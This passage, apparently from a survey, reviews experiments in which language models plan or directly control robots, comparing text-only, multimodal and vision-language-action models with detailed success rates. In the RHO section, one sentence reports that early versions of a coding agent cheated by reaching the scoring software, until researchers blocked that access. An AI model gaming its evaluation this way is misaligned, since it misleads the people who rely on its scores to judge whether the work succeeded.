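Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, mostly used text-davinci-003, a text-only model. In one experiment, a person guided a robot's arm through a sweeping motion over a table for 20 to 30 seconds. The software recorded the gripper's pose about three times a second and rounded each of its seven numbers to an integer between 0 and 100. The model received the first two-thirds of the list and wrote the last third. In another experiment, the model received the coordinates of two loops drawn on a whiteboard and wrote coordinates for a third. The new loops had the right general shape, but fine details were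 often wrong.

In a third experiment, the model had to improve on its examples. The prompt contained paths towards a cup that stopped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way there, each preceded by a score such as "80:" or "90:". It ended with "100:" and a starting position, and the model had to write a path that would earn that score. The model partly succeeded, writing paths that scored above 90, provided the examples were labelled with their scores and listed from lowest to highest.

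The same method worked for a simple balancing problem, in which a simulated cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. The moves in the first 100 rounds were random. After that the model chose the moves, and its prompt listed some of the earlier rounds with their scores, followed by the current round so far. Over the next 100 rounds the model kept the pole up for longer on average and settled into alternating pushes. This is closed-loop control, since each choice depended on the pole's current angle and speed, but there were only two possible actions and no deadline.

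Mirchandani and colleagues tested how much of this ability depends on meaning. Text-davinci-003 solved 85 of 800 abstract grid puzzles when the prompt used digits for the coloured squares, and about 44 when they replaced the digits with arbitrary fragments of text. Much of the ability, then, is a general skill at continuing sequences that requires no knowledge of objects such as tables or cups. They considered the approach unsuitable outside constrained laboratory settings because the models were slow, costly, unpredictable and unable to see.

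Di Palo and Johns (2024), in *Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics*, taught a real robot arm through pattern completion. A person moved the arm through each task ten times. The vision network DINO picked out ten points that recurred in the pictures of every demonstration, such as the handle of a mug, and a depth camera gave their coordinates. GPT-4 Turbo received these coordinates and the demonstrated paths, then the coordinates for a new scene, and wrote a path for it. The prompt told the model that it was "a pattern generator machine" and never mentioned robots.

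Di Palo and Johns described each gripper pose by the positions of three points fixed to the gripper, so the model did not have to handle angles. This worked better than the more usual format, which gives a position and an angle.

The arm succeeded in 61 of 90 attempts (68%) across nine tasks, with ten attempts at each. It wiped a plate in 8 of 10 attempts and inserted an espresso capsule in 4 of 10. A diffusion policy, a standard kind of learned robot policy, succeeded 9 times in 90 when trained on raw images from the same ten demonstrations per task. It succeeded 53 times when it received the same points as GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the improvement over the raw-image policy therefore came from DINO and the format, and GPT-4 Turbo's remaining lead of eight successes could be due to chance. The language model had the practical advantage of needing no training time, whereas each diffusion policy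 took about ten minutes to train per task. With 40 demonstrations, the diffusion policy did better than the language model on some tasks.

In *In-Context Learning Enables Robot Action Prediction in LLMs*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a similar method, called RoboPrompt, and added a useful comparison of several language models. They cut each demonstration from more than 200 frames to the 5 to 15 moments when the arm nearly stopped or the gripper opened or closed. For each of ten demonstrations, the prompt listed the objects and their positions, the instruction, and the gripper poses at those moments. They divided each axis into 100 steps, so if the workspace is a metre wide, one step is a centimetre, which is too coarse for a tight fit.

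GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 51.8% of attempts on 16 simulated tasks when given the objects' exact positions. It averaged 86% on eight of the tasks, such as closing a jar, turning a tap or pushing a button, and 17.5% on the other eight, which included sorting shapes and stacking cups. RVT-2, a specialised model trained on hundreds of demonstrations, averaged 81.4% across all 16. On a physical arm, with a separate program estimating the objects' poses, RoboPrompt stacked cubes in 9 of 10 attempts and unplugged a cable in 5 of 10.

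The comparison between models gave these success rates on the 16 simulated tasks:

| Model | Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Text only | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Text and images | 44.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | Text only | 48.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Text and images | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | Text and images | 56.3% |

Qwen2-7B, a small model trained without images, came within three points of GPT-4 Turbo, a gap of about 12 attempts in 400, and outscored GPT-4o mini. Training on images therefore seems to matter little when the prompt already contains coordinates and examples. The result also bears on the dispute about coarse motion, since Qwen2-7B managed a good deal of what Moravec's paradox and LeCun's argument imply should be hard for it.

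The model did receive robot data, though in its prompt and not in its training. The ten demonstrations are robot recordings that already show from which side to approach a drawer handle and how far to pull, so the model mainly has to shift a known movement to a new position. Yin and colleagues did find some flexibility beyond that. After examples of pressing single buttons, the model could press several in a requested order in 80% of attempts. Kwon and colleagues' prompt is the better test of what a model already knows about handling objects because it had no examples, and the only text-only model in that test did badly.

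### Walking, ten replies per simulated second

Legs are a harder test than arms because they need much faster corrections. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 control a simulated A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Each reply was a list of 12 integers, for example

57, 2, 56, 35, 68, 49, 57, 61, 60, 41, 85, 38

and each integer was a target angle for one joint, rescaled to the range 0 to 200. A proportional-derivative controller, the kind of motor loop described earlier, then drove the joints towards these angles at 200 Hz.

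The prompt had two parts. The first explained the task, the meaning and order of the numbers, and the control system. The second contained the last 50 steps of the robot's history, with 33 sensor readings and 12 joint targets per step. GPT-4 was supposed to answer ten times a second, so the history covered five seconds. It was far too slow for that, so the team paused the simulator during each reply. A ten-second walk took 100 replies, which would take more than four minutes at 2.5 seconds each, the fastest time that Berman and colleagues measured for newer models.

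The team ran five ten-second trials per variant. The robot walked on flat and uneven ground, and in one run on rough terrain it nearly fell but recovered. Without the explanations, it had almost no chance of walking. It also failed when the prompt contained past commands but no sensor readings, which shows that GPT-4 was using feedback. In 20-second trials, the robot finished 60% of the time when the prompt gave whole numbers and never finished when it gave raw decimals. GPT-4 breaks a decimal into several pieces of text but treats a small whole number as one.

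The first five seconds of history in GPT-4's prompt came from a walking policy that the team had trained by trial and error in simulation. GPT-4 therefore started with an example of a working gait and never had to discover how to walk. After five seconds, its own commands had replaced all of that history, and its joint movements looked noticeably different from the trained policy's, so it was doing more than copying.

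Wang and colleagues tried five other models or model families, all trained only on text (GPT-3.5-Turbo, text-davinci-003, Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2), and none could make the robot walk. GPT-4 was also by far the most capable model, and in 2023 there was no text-only model of similar ability with which to test whether training on images or general ability made the difference. Even with GPT-4, small changes to the wording of the prompt could ruin the gait. The team did not test the method on a physical robot.

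### What came from outside the language model

Each of these systems needed more than a language model and a robot to produce its movements, and the table lists what else each one used.

| Experiment | Language model | What the model wrote | What other people or software supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, typed commands | Llama 3 70B (text only) | Joint angles or a gripper pose | A person who watched the arm and chose each command; conversion of poses to joint angles; motor control |
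| Kwon and colleagues, household tasks | GPT-4 | A program that computes gripper poses | Object detector, depth cameras and object tracker; error messages when a program crashed; position controller |
| Mirchandani and colleagues, continued movements | text-davinci-003 (text only) | Gripper poses or positions | The beginning of the movement, or earlier attempts with scores; position controller |
| Di Palo and Johns, imitation | GPT-4 Turbo | Gripper poses as sets of three points | Ten demonstrations per task; DINO and a depth camera; position controller |
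| Yin and colleagues, imitation | GPT-4 Turbo; also Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B (text only) | Gripper poses in coarse steps | Ten demonstrations per task; exact object positions in simulation, a pose estimator on the real arm; motion controller |
| Wang and colleagues, walking | GPT-4 | Twelve joint targets | Five seconds of walking from a trained policy; 200 Hz joint controller; a simulator that waits |

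Some of this help, such as a position controller or an object detector, is ordinary engineering that would serve any task. A person operating the robot by remote control would need it too. The demonstrations and the borrowed gait, however, contain part of the skill being tested. Without the imitation and walking experiments, the remaining evidence from strictly text-only models is that Llama 3 followed typed commands, text-davinci-003 extended simple movements, and Llama 2 wrote programs that mostly crashed.

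### Tests from 2026

Language models have improved greatly since then, but most recent work on direct control uses multimodal models. The most relevant 2026 tests each differ in an important way from a direct test of whether text-only training can yield reliable physical action.

Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, replaced the images given to Claude Opus 5.5 with written descriptions, and its success rate on a simulated benchmark fell from 82.8% to 36.8%. Opus 5.5 is a multimodal model, so the result measures the effect of a poorer description and does not show how a model trained without images would perform.

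*ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (2026) gives text-only models scenes drawn in keyboard characters, similar to Patel and Pavlick's grids. The models learned to reach a goal and to pick up and place objects around obstacles, and in two-dimensional scenes they did better than comparable models that received images. Their skill also transferred from simulation to a real robot. However, the models were first given extra training on simulated movements, so they were no longer text-only when they controlled anything. The experiment shows that a grid of characters can carry enough spatial information for simple tasks, but it is weaker evidence of what the models had already learned from ordinary text.

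In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), OpenAI's o1 worked on a mechanical puzzle box using images, images with depth, or the exact symbolic state of every joint. The model chose which of the box's joints to move next, and the robot's existing software performed the movement. The experiment therefore tests the reasoning behind a plan more than the ability to specify a motion.

The closest match is *SEAR* (2026), which compares models that write manipulation programs from a toolbox. One of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash, is text-only. Nearly all of its programs for RoboLab, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, called a segmentation model to outline the named object and then computed a position from the depth image. Kwon and colleagues used the same arrangement with an older language model and less capable tools. The toolbox in *SEAR* also included a pretrained vision-language-action model, but only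 2% of the RoboLab programs, across all the models in the study, used it when the models had no library of earlier work to draw on.

DeepSeek-v4-flash, a text-only model, completed 23.1% of the RoboLab attempts, against 18.3% for Gemini-3.6-flash, a multimodal model with the same score on a general index of ability. With a library, the figures were 30.7% and 22.6% on the tasks that both had finished. The text-only model did worse on two other families of tasks, by 12.1 and 6.0 points, and it lost its lead on RoboLab when each model's best of three tries was counted. It also had no other way to find an object that the segmentation model missed. However, Gemini-3.6-flash opened an image in only 2% of its runs, so both models worked from the same numerical input for most of the comparison.

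*SEAR* is good evidence that a text-only model can match a multimodal one of similar general ability when both write programs over the same perception tools. Neither was reliable, though. Both failed most of the time on RoboLab, usually because their programs found the object but failed to grasp it. Gripper poses were also the largest source of failure for GPT-4 in Kwon and colleagues' tasks.

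## Experiments in which the model plans and other controllers move the robot

Grasping is usually the weakest step when a language model specifies a robot's movements, so many systems leave grasping to a controller programmed or trained in advance. The language model only chooses what the robot does next. Text-only models have had much of their success on physical robots this way.

### Choosing from a list of skills

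*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, Google's system for a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen. The robot had a library of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple", and a learned policy to carry out each one. PaLM, a text-only model, did the planning.

PaLM had no view of the kitchen, and a language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. In SayCan, Ahn and colleagues therefore used PaLM to calculate how probable each skill's description was as the next line of a plan, rather than letting it answer freely. A value function, a network trained on attempts scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, estimated from the current camera image the chance that each skill would work at that moment. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product.

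Suppose the robot hears "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while it faces an apple, with no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | PaLM's probability | Chance of working now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

If the robot used only PaLM's score, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. The value function's score doesn't measure whether a skill is useful for the task. Multiplying the two scores gives "find a sponge" the highest result, so the robot does that first. The software then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and computes both columns again. With the sponge in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.8, and that skill would then have the highest product. The process repeats until "done" scores highest.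 The rule assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful one makes progress with the probability PaLM assigned to it.

Three people judged each plan and each attempt to carry it out, and two of them had to agree that it was a success.

| Test | Correct plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills (101 instructions) | 84% | 74% |
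| Real office kitchen (the same 101) | 81% | 60% |
| Tasks with drawers (21 instructions) | 100% | 33% |

After the move to the real kitchen, the planner's success rate fell by 3 percentage points and the whole system's fell by 14. PaLM planned all the drawer tasks correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because the drawer policy failed partway through the sequence.

PaLM often stopped too early on long instructions, for example after bringing one of two objects, and it had trouble with requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple". Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67% overall, and from 64% to 18% on the instructions that depended most on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding the can.

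SayCan had no direct way to learn that a skill had failed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by using other software to add text to the planner's prompt after each step to report whether the last action had worked and which objects were in view. In some versions the planner could also ask a person questions. The planners were InstructGPT and PaLM, both text-only models.

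If each skill works 90% of the time, a plan of five skills succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the robot detects each failure and can retry once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the plan 95%. This assumes that the retry is as likely to work as the first attempt and that the robot detects failures without error.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a physical arm that stacked blocks and sorted food, with random errors added to its movements. Over ten runs of each task, the system succeeded 20% of the time when it received only a single list of objects at the start. Success rose to 45% with repeated object lists, 40% with reports on whether its actions had succeeded, and 90% with both. In the kitchen, where people deliberately spoiled some of the robot's actions, SayCan completed 30.8% of 120 trials and the version with both kinds of feedback completed 60.4%. A person supplied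 the object lists in the kitchen, so that result depends on better perception than the robot had. The planners also sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills involving objects that weren't there.

### Writing the controller as a program

A list of skills includes "put the block 5 cm to the left of the bowl" only if someone has prepared that skill. In *Code as Policies* (2022), another Google project, a language model trained on code wrote a short program for each command. The program could read the bowl's position from an object detector, subtract 0.05 m from one coordinate and pass the result to a movement function. It could also check a sensor repeatedly in a loop. When a program used a function that didn't exist, the system asked the model to write that function too.

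*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, counts 37 tasks in the test released with the method and identifies physical grounding as the main bottleneck. Programs work with exact symbols, but a robot's movements depend on contact, calibration and chance. The method's failures on tasks beyond simple pick-and-place in Kwon and colleagues' tests are consistent with this.

By 2026, coding agents could run their programs, read the errors and try again. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one such agent, CaP-Agent0, from CaP-X, a project that tests coding agents on robots. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the agent succeeded in 68.29% of attempts when it could call a language model up to 66 times per attempt. With only one turn and no corrections, it succeeded in 24%.

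RHO makes its corrections before the robot starts work. A coding agent edits a whole folder of programs, runs them in the simulator, reads the error messages and scores, and edits again. The software keeps every version that does best on at least one test case, because a version that is poor overall may lead to a good one later. The final program runs without further corrections from a language model. It succeeded in 490 of 700 attempts (70.0%) on the tasks that CaP-Agent0 had attempted. On household tasks with rearranged objects or altered instructions, its success rate was 45.0%, compared with 18.17% for CaP-Agent0 and 12.83% for π0.5, a widely used VLA.

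RHO's agent had practised in the simulator with a score to guide it, while CaP-Agent0 improvised, so the comparison reflects that difference as much as the difference in how they wrote code. Elmaaroufi and colleagues also had to block the agent's access to the scoring software after early versions cheated. They used general coding agents such as Codex, which usually run on multimodal models, and the programs relied on learned vision and grasping modules. But the agent received feedback as error messages, scores and written descriptions of how the scene had changed, all of which a text-only model could use.

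Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested coding agents on a physical robot dog. It divided eight of the company's researchers, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked them to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude Opus 4.1 finished its tasks in about half the other team's time. In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, approved the model's commands and told it when to move to the next task.

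| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that both teams had completed | Lines of code in total |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone (average of three runs) | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The tasks included connecting to the dog's camera and laser scanner and writing a program to detect the ball. They tested software skill, while the dog's built-in controller handled walking. Opus 4.7 walked the dog behind the ball and lined it up, but failed at the part that needed fine control, pushing the ball too clumsily to bring it back. After some practice, people with a handheld controller could bring the ball back by watching where it rolled and adjusting the next nudge. Neither human team had managed to write a program that did this, although a colleague with more robotics experience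 later did. The speed comparison rests on one team of novices per condition, but a 19-fold lead is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

Berman and colleagues measured how much a ready-made controller helps. On LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of attempts when they set the gripper's movements themselves. The team then paired each model with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed every movement for the model to accept, change or replace. All the models did far better, but none did as well as MolmoAct alone. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often.

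The models' judgement helped more on tasks the VLA handled poorly. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, several models succeeded some of the time, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion.

Results with legged robots were similar. The best models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. When a pretrained controller handled the walking, the models steered well enough for simple navigation but lost track of the robot's position on longer routes. No model completed a loop of the office corridors with a physical robot dog. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

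### A slow model above a fast one

The controller that a language model directs can itself be a VLA, as in Hi Robot (2025). *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) describes Hi Robot as a multimodal model, fine-tuned on labelled demonstrations and synthetic conversations, that gives instructions to a VLA controlling the robot. Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure, makes a similar split. The large model can run slowly because the small one keeps reacting to new images.

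The difficulty is deciding whether the large model or the fast policy should act, since the system is slow and expensive if the large model reviews every movement. *Next-Manip* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice to a cheap classifier, GPT-6 Luna. Luna looks at the scene and the recent history and decides whether the next part of the task calls for the fast policy's practised movements or for judgement and recovery from GPT-6 Astra. Once Astra has control, it decides when to hand back. The system also receives one successful demonstration of each task, cut down to the moments when the gripper opens, closes or changes course.

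On 12 simulated tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the combined system succeeded in 59.6% of attempts with Luna choosing which controller acted. The policy alone had a published score of 38.6%, and Astra alone scored 14.8%. The comparison with Astra overstates the benefit of combining the two, because Astra alone reached 43.3% when it also had the demonstration. Choosing between the controllers at random gave 30.0%, lower than Astra's 43.3%, so having two controllers helps only when the right one acts. Letting Astra choose gave 61.7%, about the same as with Luna, but raised the number of Astra calls per attempt from 29 to 76.

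Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a physical arm, with four tabletop tasks and 20 attempts at each. A π0.5 policy fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. With Astra's help, the same policy succeeded in 77.5%.

### Where help from GPT-6 Astra helped and harmed

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot, tests one multimodal model in simulation across six areas: grippers, many-fingered hands, mobile robots, navigation, walking, and humanoids that walk and handle objects. In the first three areas, the team compared Astra alone, a learned π0.5 policy alone, and a combination in which Astra reviewed the policy's proposals.

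| Tasks | Astra alone | Policy alone | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten two-armed tasks from RoboDojo | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Ten one-armed tasks from RoboLab | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Ten tasks with many-fingered hands (score out of 100, with partial credit) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |
| Fifteen kitchen tasks for a mobile robot | 33% | 23% | 39% |

Each figure comes from 50 to 75 attempts, except the policy's 16%, which the team calculated from published results. Six of the ten RoboDojo tasks came from the group where the policy had done worst, so Astra had plenty to improve. The policy helped most on tasks with difficult movements, such as folding clothes or stacking a tower. The RoboLab tasks mostly involved picking things up and putting them down. Astra could do nearly all of these tasks alone, and the policy, which had not been trained on them, gave it poor proposals to correct.

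Adding Astra could also make the policy fail at tasks it sometimes completed alone. In five attempts at each of two kitchen tasks, the policy alone set a mug in a coffee machine three times and washed lettuce twice. Astra completed neither task in any attempt, with or without the policy. In the RoboDojo runs, the policy supplied 85.6% of the movement steps, but the combination used more than half as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) as Astra alone, because Astra had to review each proposal.

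Two abilities stayed unreliable. The first was moving an object within the hand. The team gave Astra a cylinder held in a robot hand and asked it to keep the cylinder turning. Controllers that had learned the task by trial and error kept the cylinder within 0.1 radians (about 6°) of its moving target 76.9% of the time, and Astra did so 0.5% of the time. With a rectangular block, Astra and the trained controllers both held on through all five runs, but Astra turned the block too slowly and was on target 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the trained controllers. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and find a new hold while the others support it. Astra held on well but rarely changed its grip.

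The second was walking, which required Astra to produce 1,625 numbers for each half-second of a humanoid's movement: 65 values, including the position and speed of 29 joints, at 25 successive moments. A pretrained controller then tried to follow them. On one obstacle course, Astra's first attempt ended in a fall, the next three made almost no progress, and the fifth stayed upright for 30 seconds and ended 6.5 m short of the goal. A learned motion generator using the same controller reached the goal in 13 seconds. The team carried notes from one attempt to the next, so the attempts were not independent and are weak evidence of how often Astra would fail on other courses. In the fifth attempt, Astra needed 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, so the simulator was paused for about 2 hours 46 minutes to produce 30 seconds of walking.

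Astra did much better when it only planned and other controllers moved the robot. It completed 50 of 60 trials on a set of humanoid tasks when it chose actions for a pretrained whole-body controller, which coordinated the joints. In navigation, simple software turned its choices into steps of 25 cm and turns of 30°, and Astra followed spoken-style route directions to the goal in 46 of 50 attempts. It found a named object in 28 of 50 attempts in one set of buildings and 41 of 50 in another, often with long detours.

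### Demonstrations from a large model

A slow model can also produce training data for a fast one before the robot starts work. Kim and colleagues had Astra control a small physical arm in four tasks, with five human demonstrations in its prompt. It stacked cups in 8 of 10 attempts but closed a lid in only 2 of 10. After the team added short recordings of a person correcting a misaligned gripper, Astra closed the lid in 5 of 10 attempts.

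The team kept the successful runs as demonstrations. For each task, they trained one π0.5 policy on 20 human demonstrations and 20 of Astra's, and another on 40 human ones. Both policies succeeded in 41 of 80 attempts. The team didn't train a policy on the 20 human demonstrations alone, so it is unclear how much Astra's 20 added. Astra's demonstrations may have been as good as human ones, or the 20 human demonstrations may have been nearly enough on their own.

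When Astra gave instructions to the policy trained on the mixed set, the pair succeeded in 52 of 80 attempts. Successful runs took roughly 40–60% less time than when Astra controlled the robot directly. Folding a cloth took 16.3 minutes on average, compared with 31.4 for Astra alone, and the success rate was 55% in both cases. The robot still stood idle while it waited for Astra's output. In an hour-long crossword game with letter cubes, it moved for about 2 minutes 40 seconds under Astra's direct control and about 9 minutes with the policy.

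Demonstrations became cheaper to make as Astra accumulated successful runs to copy from. For the cups, the cost dropped from about $18 to $7 between the second and third successes. These figures understate what the data cost because they leave out failed attempts, and some runs took more than 100 minutes.

### What the planner and the controllers each contribute

The clearest way to measure what one part of such a system contributes is to replace it and keep the rest the same. Ahn and colleagues replaced the language model, PaLM, with FLAN, a smaller text-only model. In the mock kitchen, correct plans fell from 84% to 70% and completed tasks from 74% to 61%. The completion rate was about ten points below the planning rate with both models, so the better language model improved the plans, while the robot's skills worked about equally well with either.

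In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that a policy trained on whole tasks often fails when an agent calls on it midway, because the arm is in a position the training never covered. They therefore trained π0.5 only on the parts of tasks where the robot touches objects, from many starting positions. They told their agent, the multimodal model Claude Opus 5.5, to bring the gripper to 8–12 cm above the grasp point before handing control to π0.5.

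In simulated scenes with random changes, this system succeeded in 98.4% of attempts. Another system, which combined the same Opus 5.5 agent with a policy trained on whole tasks, succeeded in 72.0%. The agent's knowledge of objects was the same in both, so the extra 26 points came from the new policy and the handover. The agent also mattered, since a π0.5 policy trained on the same contact data and on whole tasks succeeded in only 40.0% of attempts without the agent.

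A high score from a system like this is therefore good evidence that the language model can choose sensible steps, but weak evidence that it can control a robot's movements. The strongest support for text-only training comes from PaLM and InstructGPT, which planned household jobs well when other software supplied information about what was possible and what had just happened, while the learned skills did the grasping. Most of the positions on grounding and dexterity would predict this.

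The controllers also limit what better planning can achieve. Huang and colleagues noted that their own robot can do no more than its skills allow, however well the language model reasons. PaLM's drawer plans were already perfect, so better planning alone could not have raised the 33% success rate.

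## Vision-language-action models and their results

Several of the controllers that did the grasping for GPT-6 Astra or Claude were versions of π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Unlike text-only models, VLAs are trained on many hours of recorded robot movement. How well they perform, and where they fail, gives some idea of how much that training helps.

### Training on demonstrations

Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Google used two such models for RT-2, and the largest version had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The company Physical Intelligence started its first model, π0, from a 3-billion-parameter model, partly because a small model can respond quickly enough to control a robot.

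The developers then collect demonstrations. For RT-2, as Lee recounts, Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had people steer them through more than 130,000 short tasks over 17 months. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, most from its own seven robot set-ups and the rest from public collections. People also label the recordings with instructions, sometimes for segments only two seconds long.

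Each recording supplies many training examples. An example pairs the robot's inputs at one instant (camera images, joint angles and the instruction) with the operator's next commands. For instance, an image of an open gripper just above a block, with the instruction to put the block in the bowl, is paired with a command to move down. Training adjusts the network until it outputs nearly the same commands. The network receives no formulas for friction or the arm's geometry, so it has to learn what it needs about them from the examples.

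Google trained RT-2 on robot data mixed with the original web data, because training on robot data alone could make the model lose some of its ability to interpret images and text.

### Movements as tokens

A vision-language model writes by choosing tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a movement is a set of continuous numbers. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, bridged the gap by cutting the range of each number into 256 equal bins and giving each bin a token. Suppose one command can move the gripper up to 5 cm either way along an axis. The range is then 10 cm, and each bin is

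100 mm / 256 ≈ 0.39 mm

wide, so the rounding does little harm. In the string quoted earlier, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", the leading 1 belongs to a signal for ending the attempt. The next three numbers are changes in position. On a 10 cm range, 128 means almost no movement, 91 means 14 mm in the negative direction and 241 means 44 mm in the positive direction.

One of Google's two starting models, PaLI-X, already had a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, and the team used those tokens to represent robot movements. The other, PaLM-E, did not have a token for each number, so the team gave new meanings to its 256 rarest tokens. A fragment of an obscure word, for example, now stood for a movement of 14 mm. PaLM-E's earlier knowledge of that fragment didn't help the robot, so the model had to learn the new meaning from demonstrations. The two versions still did about equally well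 on average in unfamiliar settings, which suggests that prior knowledge of written numbers mattered little here, though the two starting models also differed in other ways.

Models that output actions as tokens are slow because they produce the tokens one at a time. A robot with two arms may need 14 numbers per command, which at 50 commands a second comes to 700 tokens a second. Even the small version of RT-2, with 5 billion parameters, produced only about five commands a second for a single arm.

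### Movements out of noise

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds a second, smaller network to the vision-language model. This "action expert" has 300 million parameters and uses the larger network's processing of the images and the instruction to output all the numbers for a movement at once. It learns by flow matching, which is also used to generate images. The network starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a sensible movement, and it learns the direction and speed of the shift from training.

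In training, the software takes a recorded action A, draws random noise ε, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded action. In between, it travels in a straight line with constant velocity A − ε. The network v receives the mixture, the value of τ and the observation o, and has to estimate that velocity. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the average squared error:

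L = E ‖ v(A_τ, o) − (A − ε) ‖²

(Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their own rule for generating actions needs A − ε.)

Take a single number, a movement of 3 cm to the right, and let the noise be −1. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, and the right answer for the velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. When the robot is working, there is no recorded action to aim at. The software draws fresh noise and applies the learned velocity ten times, with δ = 0.1:

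A_τ+δ = A_τ + δ × v(A_τ, o)

If the draw is again −1 and the network has learned well, each step adds 0.4 and the number arrives at 3.

Flow matching solves a problem with imitation. Suppose a cup stands in the way, and half of the operators went 3 cm left of it and half 3 cm right. A network trained to output one number with the smallest squared error would learn the average, 0, and hit the cup. With flow matching, each noise sample ends up on the side where it started. RT-2 also avoids the average, because it assigns a probability to every bin, but it generates actions much more slowly.

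Newer models combine the two methods. In π0.7, the vision-language part learns to predict action tokens, and the action expert learns by flow matching. The designers do not use the expert's training errors to update the vision-language part.

### Action chunks

π0 does not predict one command at a time. It outputs a chunk of 50, which lasts one second on a robot that runs at 50 Hz. As with the batches of movements that a language model can return, the later commands rest on an old picture. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, therefore have the robot carry out only 15 or 25 of the 50 commands before a new chunk replaces the rest, so at 50 Hz a fresh look at the scene affects the movement every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

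The arm also has to keep moving while the network computes. During training, the team simulates delays of up to 12 commands, or 240 milliseconds, so that the model learns to continue smoothly from movements already under way.

### From RT-2 to π0.5

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials with RT-2 in 2023. On instructions covered in its training, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a predecessor with only 35 million parameters that was trained on the same robot data. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as the next best systems. It could also carry out instructions that were not covered by any demonstration. In one trial that Lee describes, the robot moved a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who did not appear in the robot data.

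Brohan and colleagues say that RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data, only new ways to use the movements in its demonstrations. It could move a can to a photograph of a named person because the web data had taught it to recognize the face and the demonstrations had taught it to move a can. This roughly matches what Moravec's paradox would suggest, but the web data included images, so RT-2's results can't show what text alone would have added.

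OpenVLA followed in 2024, with 7 billion parameters and publicly available weights. Its training data came from a public collection of recordings from 22 robots. Like RT-2, it output commands as tokens, one command at a time. When Black and colleagues trained it on their own recordings, it struggled with tasks such as folding shirts, whereas π0 was nearly perfect at folding shirts and at the easier of two table-clearing tasks. They gave each system ten attempts per task and awarded partial credit. π0 trained for more than four times as many steps, but a version stopped at OpenVLA's 160,000 steps still scored higher.

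For harder tasks, π0 needed further training on the task itself, using about five hours of recordings for the simplest and 100 hours or more for the most complex. π0.5, released in April 2025, was designed to work in unfamiliar places. According to Physical Intelligence, it can control a mobile robot well enough to clean up a kitchen or bedroom the robot has never been in. Other teams have had less success with it. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a physical arm, for example, it failed most of the time even after extra training on each task.

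### The leading models of 2026

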